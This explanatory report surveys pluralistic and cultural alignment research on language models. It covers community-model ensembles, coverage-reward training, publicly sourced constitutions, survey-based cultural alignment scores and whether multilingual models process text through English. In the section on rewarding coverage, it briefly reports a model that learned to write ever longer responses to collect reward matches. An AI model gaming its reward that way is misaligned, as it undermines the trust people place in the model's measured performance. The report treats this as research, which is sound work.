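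For the larger of the two Llama 2 models, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 before alignment to 0.55 after it, and the distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. The distance also rose in nearly every other comparison. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, where it fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the researchers could not confirm that the "after" model was built from the "before" one.

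These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. Soon afterwards, *Modular Pluralism* (2024) similarly found that models without alignment training matched national survey answers 11.5% better on average than aligned models. It also found a benefit of narrowing, because aligned models were rightly confident about clear moral cases where models without that training hedged. However, aligned models were also confident about ambiguous cases, where they should not have been.

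*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of work published up to October 2026, describes newer methods that train models directly on the distribution of survey answers. If such methods work, the narrowing came from what the training rewarded, and alignment does not have to cause it. Wu and Bodhwani also warn against treating variety as a goal in itself, since a narrow distribution is correct when people agree.

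### Adding community models

Modular Pluralism is also the name of a system, which a team from the University of Washington and New York University built to pursue all three kinds of pluralism without retraining the main model. The team fine-tuned six copies of a small open-weight model, Mistral-7B, on news and social media with left, centre or right leanings. Each copy comments on the user's question, and the main model then uses the comments in one of three ways:

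- For Overton pluralism, it summarizes all the comments in one response.
- For steerable pluralism, it picks the comment that best fits the requested attribute and answers on that basis.
- For distributional pluralism, it produces a separate answer distribution dᵢ after reading each comment. The system then combines them as d = Σ wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the community's share of the population.

On average, the system covered 68.5% more of the values on a reference list and reduced the distance from national survey answers by 14.9%. The reduction was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), which is unsurprising because the training texts were mostly American and Western. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Nigerian respondents rose from 0.274 to 0.296. Adding a seventh model trained on descriptions of African cultures reduced the distance for Nigeria and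 Kenya by 6.7% on average. This is an easy fix, but using one model for all of Africa is a very coarse way to represent a community.

The main model also has a lot of control over what the final response includes. On average, the final response reflected only 51.2% of the community models' comments, and about a third of its sentences came from no community model.

### Rewarding coverage

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained single small models to give several perspectives without any instruction to do so. They started from a dataset of social situations, each with a list of perspectives on it. After some fine-tuning on the format, the model wrote a group of responses to each situation, and a second program matched the perspectives in each response one-to-one with those on the list. The main reward was coverage,

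r = (listed perspectives matched) / (all listed perspectives),

so a response that matched four out of ten would get 0.4. A smaller reward, with a fifth of the weight, went to responses whose perspectives differed from one another. Training then made the responses that scored above their group's average more likely. Without the smaller reward, the model learned to write longer and longer responses to pick up extra matches.

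On test questions from the same dataset, their 8-billion-weight model scored 47.2 out of 100. GPT-5.4, explicitly instructed to give several perspectives, and a version of Modular Pluralism both scored 39.2. On a separate benchmark GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher, at 0.441 against 0.428, so part of the advantage probably comes from training on similar lists. Still, the result shows that reinforcement learning can broaden a model's answers if the reward favors breadth.

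Fu and colleagues describe their target as "genuine human perspectives", but a ChatGPT model generated the perspectives in the original dataset and people reviewed them. Reviewers can more easily reject a bad perspective than notice a missing one. The new model gets no credit for a viewpoint that ChatGPT did not generate.

### Asking the public for principles

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, trains models with a method called Constitutional AI. A "constitution" is a list of principles, such as an instruction to choose the most respectful response, and training favours answers that fit them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public supply the principles. A sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. Moderators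 removed duplicate, irrelevant and offensive statements, which left 275.

The researchers did not simply pick the most popular statements. Software first sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike (there turned out to be two), and then computed each statement's group-aware consensus,

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s),

the product, over all groups g, of the estimated chance that a member agrees with statement s. Suppose one group has 80 members and the other 20. If 98% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement, its overall support is 88.4%, but its GAC is only 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. A statement with 88% support in both groups is slightly less popular overall and has a GAC of 0.77. The actual cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have entered the constitution.

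*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule, which seems about half right. The formula keeps only common ground. This gives a smaller group something close to a veto, but only if the software recognizes it as a group, and no group can add a principle that the others dislike.

The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested and did equally well at language and mathematics. But its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans of every political leaning, probably because it more often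 declined to give an opinion. People may not want a model to mirror them. These Americans asked for impartiality, which a model that copied their opinions would not have provided.

It is less certain whether the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

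### Whose judgments count

Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism means little until it names the people whose judgments define success. Their example uses the total variation distance between two distributions,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. Applied to the question about parents, it could run as follows. Imagine equal numbers of older and younger people, of whom 80% of the older and 20% of the younger say that children alone are responsible. A model gets this backwards and attributes 20% agreement to the older people and 80% to the younger. Overall, both the people and the model come out at 50%, so the distance is 0, although within each age group it is 0.6. The model's developer could truthfully report a perfect match with the nation.

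Dividing people into smaller groups would reveal the error, but the groups soon become too small for reliable estimates. Splitting the Korean survey's 7,300 households by the respondent's sex, six age bands and the country's 17 regions would leave about 36 households per group.

Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, only 29 were clear enough to classify by both the kind of pluralism and the group of people measured. Four of these covered Overton pluralism, all for whole populations with no breakdown by country or subgroup. So the review found no study that had tested whether a model covers the range of opinion that Koreans consider reasonable, which is roughly the test a localized model would need to pass.

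### Categories that nobody affected chose

A model could meet all three definitions and still describe the world in terms that the people concerned never accepted. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls this problem *ontological flattening*. It has four conditions:

1. A concept is contested or depends on its context.
2. An AI system fixes it as a category, a proxy, a metric or a rule for adding up judgments.
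3. Disagreement about it disappears or counts as noise.
4. The people affected have no real power to challenge or revise the choice.

The fourth condition separates flattening from ordinary simplification, which every computer system needs.

Mushkani's cases concern city streets. In one project, community organizations helped produce 634 concepts of a good public space, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images 37,710 times. To train an image generator, the project turned these judgments into simple preferences by majority vote, although many were neutral. A neutral judgment could mean that the trade-off was even, that the images showed too little, or that people disagreed, and the training format could not distinguish between these meanings. In another project, 12 people rated 60 locations, and a model extended their ratings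 to about 45,000 street images. The model risked reducing inclusivity to how a street looks, while participants had linked it to acceptance and belonging.

The evidence is thin, because the cases are Mushkani's own companion projects in a single field and none compares a flattened system with one that avoids the problem. But the diagnosis fits the methods above quite well. Researchers chose left, centre and right as the communities in Modular Pluralism. ChatGPT wrote the perspectives that Fu and colleagues rewarded. Huang and colleagues limited the public constitution to 95 ideas because Anthropic's had 95. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern across the industry, where the workers who rate answers often have no say in which values take priority because a manager or client decides.

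The eldest child's dilemma has the same problem. A family might see it as a question of gratitude, or of what the parents themselves want. Neither view fits on Jeripity Venkata's scale from collectivist to individualist, so a chatbot that covered every point on the scale would still omit both.

Mushkani distinguishes outcome pluralism, which concerns what a system produces, from procedural pluralism, which gives affected people authority over its categories, evidence and revision. *Model Plurality*, a 2024 position paper, proposes changing the models themselves. It warns that similar models could "homogenize the very ontologies with which we think", and calls for variety in data, architecture, training methods and the wider ecosystem so that new values can emerge. This is close to Hui's view. Having separate developers is probably not enough to produce such variety, though, since the Chinese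 models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people.

In *some notes on value alignment*, Daniel Bashir uses Hui's ideas to challenge Gabriel. He argues that alignment comes after the basic choices about what a technology is, so a system already embodies some values by the time anyone asks whose it should have. His example is *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), a Chinese conception in which harmony with the cosmos made a government legitimate. In a society that built technology on that understanding, alignment might not arise as a separate problem.

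This contradicts Gabriel less than it first appears to. Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load any values they like afterwards. He notes that reinforcement learning maximizes a total reward, which suits utilitarian ethics better than an ethics of rights. Bashir concedes that Gabriel takes such issues into account. He also says that tianxia is impossible for people who no longer believe in Heaven, so it cannot serve them as an alternative. His more practical criticism is that Gabriel leaves open who would control the fair procedures.

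### One fair system or many weak ones

Defenders of shared systems can reply that separate systems only move the minority problem into each society. A Korean model that follows Korean opinion would still favor the majority in Korea, and the minority may have no alternative. Gabriel gives three reasons to prefer global principles to each society's own: some societies accept oppressive practices, decent societies with different moralities still come into conflict, and advanced AI may be hard to divide by country, as the internet's basic protocols have been.

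*Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026), a study of organizations, illustrates the first reason. It estimated how much weight past German credit decisions gave to each fact about an applicant. Sex and marital status together had a weight of 0.16 and being a foreign worker 0.13, close to the 0.17 for length of employment. A model that followed this lender's policy faithfully would succeed by the standard of steerable pluralism and might well discriminate against women and foreigners.

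Sharing a system is also cheaper for a small language community. If it joins one like Modular Pluralism, it needs only one small fine-tuned model to get the abilities of the main model, whereas on its own it would probably end up with a weaker chatbot. A rule such as group-aware consensus can also protect it from larger groups, which would not be guaranteed with a separate national model.

All this seems right about protection from one's neighbours, but it does not protect anyone from the provider. The participants in Collective Constitutional AI had no right to reopen the constitution, and whoever runs a shared system can easily drop its fair procedure. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that one should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what has to be given up, and that institutions have to keep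 negotiating the answer. A shared system might serve minorities best if they had an enforceable right to change its categories and rules, which none of the three methods gives them.

### How far the methods reach

The table applies the tests for technodiversity and the levels of difference to the three methods as the researchers built them.

| Method | Levels it changes | Adoption | Different knowledge and purpose | Control |
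|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular Pluralism | Outputs; value targets; data, through the added models | Possible if communities train their own models; here researchers did | Different texts, same kind of model | Mostly with the owner of the main model |
| Overton reinforcement learning | Outputs; value targets; training data; probably internal representations | Possible for anyone who can retrain a small model | Little: a new reward within a standard method | With whoever trains and runs the model |
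| Collective Constitutional AI | Outputs; value targets; probably internal representations | Limited: participants propose and vote once | Public principles, same technical knowledge | With Anthropic |

None of these methods changes the basic learning method or requires different hardware, so they add a good deal of diversity in values but almost none in technical systems. Fu and colleagues' approach may offer communities the most independence, although they did not design it for that. They used small open-weight models and published their code, so a community with modest computers could replace ChatGPT's list of perspectives with its own. The community would then control the model and decide which views count as reasonable, but it would still rely on a network that someone else pretrained.

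## Cultural alignment as measured by surveys

*Cultural alignment* is how closely a model's answers match those of people from a given country or culture. Researchers usually measure it with opinion surveys. The aim is distributional pluralism with a country as the population. A community that trains its own model will want such a measure to see whether the model's answers resemble its members' views. A developer who claims that a localized model represents its country better than a general one needs one so that customers can check the claim.

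### From questionnaire to score

Most studies use one of two questionnaires. The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. Its latest wave covers 66 countries, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The questionnaire of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede has 24 questions, and standard equations convert a country's answers into six scores, such as individualism and "power distance" (how far people accept unequal power). The procedure is much the same with either:

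1. Researchers drop questions that make no sense for a program, such as those about its income or health.
2. They put each remaining question to the model with its answer options. They may also translate the question or name a country.
3. They turn the model's output into a distribution over the options. They can read off the probability the model gives each option, ask many times and count, or ask the model to state percentages.
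4. They work out what share of a country's respondents chose each option.
5. They compare the two distributions question by question and average the results.

Some studies also place the model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from World Values Survey data. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority (*The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*). The other axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as equality and a say in decisions. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators behind the map, including trust in other people, the importance of God, petition signing and whether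 abortion is justifiable. Factor analysis condenses these into two scores per respondent, and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' scores.

In the best-known use of the map, Tao and colleagues (2024) put its ten questions to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which tabulates early studies, reports that the answers reflected Western European values. Telling the models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers closer to that country's values for over 70% of countries.

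GlobalOpinionQA skips the map and compares answers directly. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled its 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the international polls of the Pew Research Center. They define the similarity between model *m* and country *c* as

S(m, c) = (1/n) Σ Sim(P_m(· | q), P_c(· | q)),

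where the sum runs over the n questions and Sim is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were most similar to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

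### One score worked by hand

Suppose 60%, 30% and 10% of a country's respondents choose the three options of a question, and a model gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. Call these distributions P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares each with their midpoint M, here (0.75, 0.20, 0.05):

JS(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y)).

For the people, KL(P‖M) = 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.75) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.2) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.082. For the model, KL(Q‖M) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.2) + 0 ≈ 0.137. The average is about 0.110 and its square root about 0.33, so the similarity is about 0.67. Durmus and colleagues do not specify the base of the logarithm in their definition. With natural logarithms, the similarity for the same answers would be 0.72.

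Other studies use other distances. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. On this measure the example model scores 0.80. A model that gives each option a third scores 0.75, which is lower, but on the first measure it scores 0.72 (with base-2 logarithms), which is higher than the example model. The paper reports an average of 0.862 for GPT-5 across 66 countries, and a model can get a long way toward that score without any information about a country.

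### What averages hide

Many studies compare only average answers, as the map does. On a question with a scale from 1 to 10, half the people in one country might answer 5 and half 6, while in another country half answer 1 and half answer 10. Both averages are 5.5, so a country split between two extremes can sit in the same place on the map as a country of moderates. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half matches both averages, although nobody in the second country gives either answer. The Jensen–Shannon distance would reveal this mismatch, since it would be 0 for the first country and 1 for the second.

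Comparing full distributions still misses how people's answers to different questions correlate. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested whether four small open-weight models reproduce such correlations. Libovický computed the correlation between answers to each pair of questions, both across human respondents and across repeated runs of the model, and measured the distance between the two tables of correlations.

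Mistral 7B's average answers were as close to the American averages as those of Western countries are to one another. But its table of correlations was 1.62 away from the American one, while no two countries in the study were more than 0.95 apart. Its answers were too consistent with one another to resemble those of a plausible population of Americans, even though it matched the average American on individual questions.

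That good match on the averages also depended on sampling the model's answers according to their probabilities. When Libovický always took the most likely next token instead, the gap between the model and the Americans grew from 0.022 to 0.188, more than twice the largest gap between any two of the countries. He estimates that a stable result needs about 100 samples per question, but most earlier studies took one to ten.

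Some scores reward a model for ignoring minority answers. Suppose a score counts how often the model's answer matches that of an individual respondent. In the 60–30–10 example, a model that draws its answers in the right proportions matches 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, but one that always gives the top answer matches 60% of the time. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, found this pattern when they trained six small models on World Values Survey answers. Every model's alignment score rose, but their measure of how much answers differ between people from different countries fell from above 17 to below 11. For real respondents, that measure is 37.9.

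### How stable the scores are

Survey designers have long known that a question's layout affects people's answers. It also affects models' answers, sometimes more than nationality affects people's. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often moved by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

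They also tested the models' choices rather than their stated values. GPT-4o rewrote job application letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and the models rated the results. Asking the models to give reasons before rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.770 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same change shifted their preference on power distance by only 0.015, so the instability differed between cultural dimensions.

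Earlier work found that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues revisited this finding by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries. A ranking of countries appeared when the model had to prefer one side, but when it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time.

Liu and colleagues seem to contradict this. They asked eight models to state percentages, then shuffled the options or changed the examples in the prompt. The countries' new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.966 or higher. Both results can be right, because the correlation stays high if a change of layout raises or lowers every country's score together, and stating percentages is probably steadier than picking one option. So the order of countries may be fairly reliable even where the answers are not.

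A 2026 replication points the same way. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the map's ten questions to twelve models from the United States, Europe, China and a Saudi-Chinese project. Every model they could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, as in the 2024 study. Its exact position was much less certain. Switching the prompt from a neutral tone to a friendly or combative one moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between countries, although it moved one Chinese model by only 0.11. To compare noise with signal, they computed

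NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

for each model and question. Here σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers when it repeats the same prompt, σ_prompt is the spread across 30 wordings, and σ_culture is the spread between models. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases.

This is a good reason not to rank models by small differences on the map, but it is weaker evidence about whether models differ from people. The denominator measures only how far models differ from one another, so if all twelve leaned equally toward the West, the ratio would be high even though the lean was obvious.

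Two models refused so many questions that Nguyen and Ahmad could not place them. One of them, AceGPT, was the only model in the study built for Arabic. It refused to answer the question on national pride.

### Consistency and language ability

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tests whether models that speak a language better also answer more like its speakers. It covers three of Google's Gemma models and three OpenAI models, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. The researchers told each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic and to write down the replies, rather than asking for its own opinion. A second model labelled each reply for or against, and the researchers correlated the simulated share in favour with the real share across topics.

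Better language skills correlated with better cultural alignment for the Gemma models in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and the correlation was negative in Dutch. Five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch, but none leaned toward American values in Portuguese. The best alignment scores were only about 0.4.

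The strongest predictor of alignment was self-consistency, the correlation between a model's answers and its own answers to the same topics on another occasion. Repeated samples of human respondents correlate at 0.66 to 0.84, and the models scored lower. Part of this result is arithmetic. If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of two measurements with repeats of themselves, one should expect to observe

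r_observed = r_true × √(r₁ r₂).

If a model's answers correlate at only 0.25 when the same questions are repeated, it would score about 0.5 against error-free Danish survey data even if its underlying leanings matched the Danes' perfectly. A newer model may therefore score higher because its answers are more consistent rather than because its leanings are closer to the Danes'. Rystrøm and colleagues include consistency in their statistical model for this reason, but many comparisons of alignment scores do not account for it.

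### From one topic to others, and from a prompt to a culture

Khan and colleagues also asked whether alignment on a few topics predicts alignment on the rest. They had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, grouped the countries by their scores on all six cultural dimensions, and checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. With one or two dimensions, agreement was close to chance. The same was true of the human data, so this is a limit on what can be inferred from a few dimensions rather than a defect of the models. Agreement was high with four or five dimensions, as expected, since those make up most of the full set.

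Their third test was whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's people and another's, and it was still 1.94 times after software optimized the prompt. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better guide to a nation's views than a model instructed to imitate it. That may be too harsh, because the test probably compared a model's single choice on each question with national averages, since GlobalOpinionQA records each country's overall distribution of answers. An individual Russian would also be further from the Russian average than the French average is.

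Survey results also depend on how the model is prompted. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict how a person from a country would answer, its answers moved 0.073 closer to the real ones, more than twice the gain from telling it to answer as that person. This may be because prediction draws on what a model knows about a country, while role-play mixes that knowledge with how the model itself tends to answer. A historian can predict what Victorians would say about divorce without sharing their views. A survey score may therefore reflect knowledge about a culture, which is useful but differs from having that culture's values.

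### Nations, attitudes and a moment in time

Even a perfectly stable score would rest on a narrow idea of culture, because it usually treats a nation as the unit. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that averaging within a country hides disagreement and that it is unclear how to handle dissent. Rystrøm and colleagues suspect that the national level is too simple. A single village, which can be a locality in Hui's sense, would hardly show up in a national sample of 1,500.

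Dividing people by language instead of nation is also a problem, because a language's political lean can vary by topic. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared what a model treats as politically neutral across 16 languages and 14 topics. No language had a fixed lean, and two languages that were far apart on one topic could be close on another or swap sides.

Each survey also records only one point in time. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with two decades of survey results from 40 countries. The models placed most countries near their latest surveyed positions, though several years behind. They understated how much countries had changed, added change where there had been little, and rarely reproduced reversals. Testing the models against only the latest wave would not have revealed these errors.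 The survey data were too coarse to classify how 19 of the 40 countries had changed.

The surveys also use fixed questions about attitudes, which their designers chose decades ago. Libovický adds that survey research relies on a link between what people say and what they do. A man who says that men should share the housework may vote accordingly, but nobody has shown that a model's survey answers predict the values in its other writing.

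Surveys leave out practice altogether, including what people can make, how they learned to make it, and what they think their tools are for, which are the subject of cosmotechnics. The World Values Survey asks whether people are optimistic about science and technology, but two people can give the same answer although one builds canals and the other has never repaired anything. Hui's butcher and his less skilled colleagues might also answer identically. The study of migration and cultural similarity got somewhat closer to practice by comparing countries by Facebook users' interests in food and drink, but an interest in a food doesn't show that someone can make it.

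A high score on survey alignment establishes little about a system. A program that stored the published results of the World Values Survey and printed the percentages for any country and question would score perfectly for every country surveyed, yet it could not advise anyone about their parents. The score measures only one kind of output. It doesn't cover the three tests for technodiversity, which are whether people can change a system, what knowledge the system rests on and who controls it.

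### What a crude measure can expose

Defenders of surveys can accept most of this and reply that a crude measure that works the same way everywhere can reveal biases that theory, such as writing on cosmotechnics, cannot. For example, DeepSeek-R1's answers, like those of the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested, did not closely resemble Chinese people's. Liu and colleagues found that its answers were closest to those of countries such as the United States and Chile, and that its pattern across countries resembled GPT-4's.

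*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) used statements from debates instead of survey questions and found that two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, together reflected Chinese values closely, although DeepSeek alone was nearer to the American models on some of Hofstede's dimensions. The method of measurement also matters here, so a claim about the values of Chinese models in general needs more than one kind of test.

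Survey results are most trustworthy when they show a large error. Reordering the options would probably not close the gap between 1.35% and 83% on democracy and the economy, and the lean toward self-expression has appeared in models from several countries. A high score is weaker evidence, because a model can get one by copying the majority, matching averages or memorizing published results. Developers of localized models can still use surveys to find failures. If Mi:dm 2.0 answered the World Values Survey more like an American than like a Korean, KT would struggle to defend its claim that the model reasons from within Korean society.

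## Whether multilingual models process other languages through English

Models from several countries lean in the same direction when they answer surveys, possibly because they all work through English internally, whatever language the user writes in. A 2023 Estonian news report said that a chatbot "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". If that were right, a Korean chatbot built on such a model would translate the user's Korean into English, work out a reply in English, and translate it back into Korean.

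### Reading a half-finished computation

A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and each layer revises that list by adding something to it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ(states of this token and the earlier ones).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by a matrix U, which gives a score to every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

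p = softmax(U h).

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 a prompt that contained no English. It listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word *fleur* and a blank for the Chinese. The correct answer was 花 ("flower"). Hidden states have the same length in every layer, so researchers can apply the model's final step to a middle layer and see which word it would produce, a technique called the logit lens. Through the first half of the network, the logit lens showed nothing intelligible. It then showed the English word "flower", and switched to 花 only near the end.

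The language that a model's intermediate states resemble most, if there is one, is its *latent language*. The logit lens can suggest what it is, but it only reads the states and cannot show whether the English word does any work. Two other techniques go further. In *activation steering*, researchers add a vector v to the hidden state during the computation,

h ← h + γv,

where γ sets the strength and v might be the state for "flower" minus the state for "stone". If the output then turns to flowers, the direction v matters to the model. In *feature tracing*, researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal steps using "features", each of which ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as flowers or an opening quotation mark in French. They follow which features activate which others, then suppress or swap some of them to check the account.

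### The case for a detour through English

English made up 89.7% of Llama 2's training text and Chinese 0.13%. Wendler and colleagues tested three sizes of the model on translating words, repeating them and using them to complete sentences, with 139 Chinese words and similar or smaller sets in German, French and Russian. They used the logit lens, which converts a layer's internal state into a prediction of the next token. When the largest model translated into Chinese, the predictions through layer 40 had an entropy of about 14 bits, equivalent to a choice among some 16,000 equally likely tokens out of 32,000. From layer 41 to 70, the entropy fell to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to two to four tokens, and the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more likely in the last ten layers.

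Wendler and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 works with "concepts that are biased toward English", but they did not go as far as saying that it translates into English. They measured how closely the hidden state lines up with the directions that represent words, on a scale where a typical word scores 100%. The state scored only about 20% during the English phase and 30% at the end, so most of it did not correspond to a word in any language.

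Llama 2 dates from 2023, and many later models were trained on more varied text. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the hidden states before the word itself. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. The models' developers list one, five, eight and twenty-three training languages respectively, so the English equivalent appeared first less often in the more multilingual models. The models also differ in size, which might explain part of the gap. English equivalents appeared first most often for nouns and verbs. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but *du* and *le* did not.

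Schut and colleagues also steered the models toward 72 topic words while asking for output in a particular language. Vectors computed from English sentences worked best, even when the output was in another language. They argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the inner space were neutral. This is better evidence than the lens results because it involves an intervention, but the English advantage may only reflect how well the vectors were estimated. Each vector is estimated from a few sentences, and a model trained on far more English may give a less noisy estimate from English sentences, even for a direction that all languages share.

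Feature tracing supports an intermediate position. In 2025 Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" when prompted in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model produced a synonym in the language of the request. But the shared features had more direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages, which makes English something like a default. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, count this work as evidence for English dominance, although the findings seem to support shared concepts at least as strongly.

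The pattern extends to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, cut off the written reasoning of three DeepSeek models at various points, in eleven languages, and asked for the answer to a mathematics problem at once. With no reasoning at all, the largest model already solved about a fifth of the school-level problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese. To exclude cases where the model had already written the answer down, they computed

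LRS = ∫ a(r) (1 − g(r)) dr,

where r is the share of the reasoning that the model could see, a(r) its accuracy, and g(r) the share of correct cases in which the answer was already visible. The largest model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. On competition problems it scored 0.06 and 0.00, so there the hidden computation was not enough in any language.

Inside the models, the answer emerged along a similar path in every language, and the researchers describe this path as centred on English. However, similarity between English and Swahili states is symmetric, so it shows that the languages share a computation but not that the computation belongs to English. Showing that would take more evidence, for example that each language's states are closer to those of English than to those of any other language.

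### Models raised on Japanese, Chinese or no English

If models process other languages through English because of their training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should behave differently. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 with further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of Japanese and English. The test used words that Japanese and Chinese write differently, such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle"), because a shared character, like the one for "flower", would not show which of the two languages a model was using.

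When LLM-jp repeated Japanese words or used them to fill gaps in Japanese sentences, its middle layers contained almost no English, while Swallow's contained both languages. When LLM-jp produced Chinese, its middle layers favoured Japanese over English, but when it produced French, they favoured English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) cites a similar finding for a Chinese version of Llama, which used Chinese as its main internal language for all inputs.

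The latent language therefore does not have to be English. It usually is because English usually dominates the training text. This answers the complaint that AI must think in English, but not the wider complaint about one language dominating others. A French speaker who used the Chinese version of Llama would still depend on a foreign intermediary language, Chinese instead of English.

Newer models vary too. Tamo and colleagues found a persistent lean toward English in the early and middle layers of the Chinese model Qwen-3-32B, and none in BLOOM, an older multilingual model. But BLOOM is weak evidence that a model can avoid this lean and still perform well, since it solved under 1% of the school mathematics problems in a test where Qwen solved two-thirds. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the lens to the first token of written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted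 to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese did. The paper describes this result as only suggestive.

All these models had seen a good deal of English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed that complication by training their own. They built small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English at between 90% and 20% of the text, and another with no English and equal parts of the other four languages. They then traced features and gave each one a multilingual score, which is the Shannon index with languages in place of species, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feature that responds to flowers equally in all five languages scores 1, and one that responds only to the French word scores 0.

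In every twelve-layer model, the score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. So a shared middle space does not depend on English or any dominant language. The researchers could also change the output language by suppressing the late features for one language and substituting those for another. For *fleur*, this would mean that the middle layers determine the concept, and the last layers determine whether the output is 花 or "flower".

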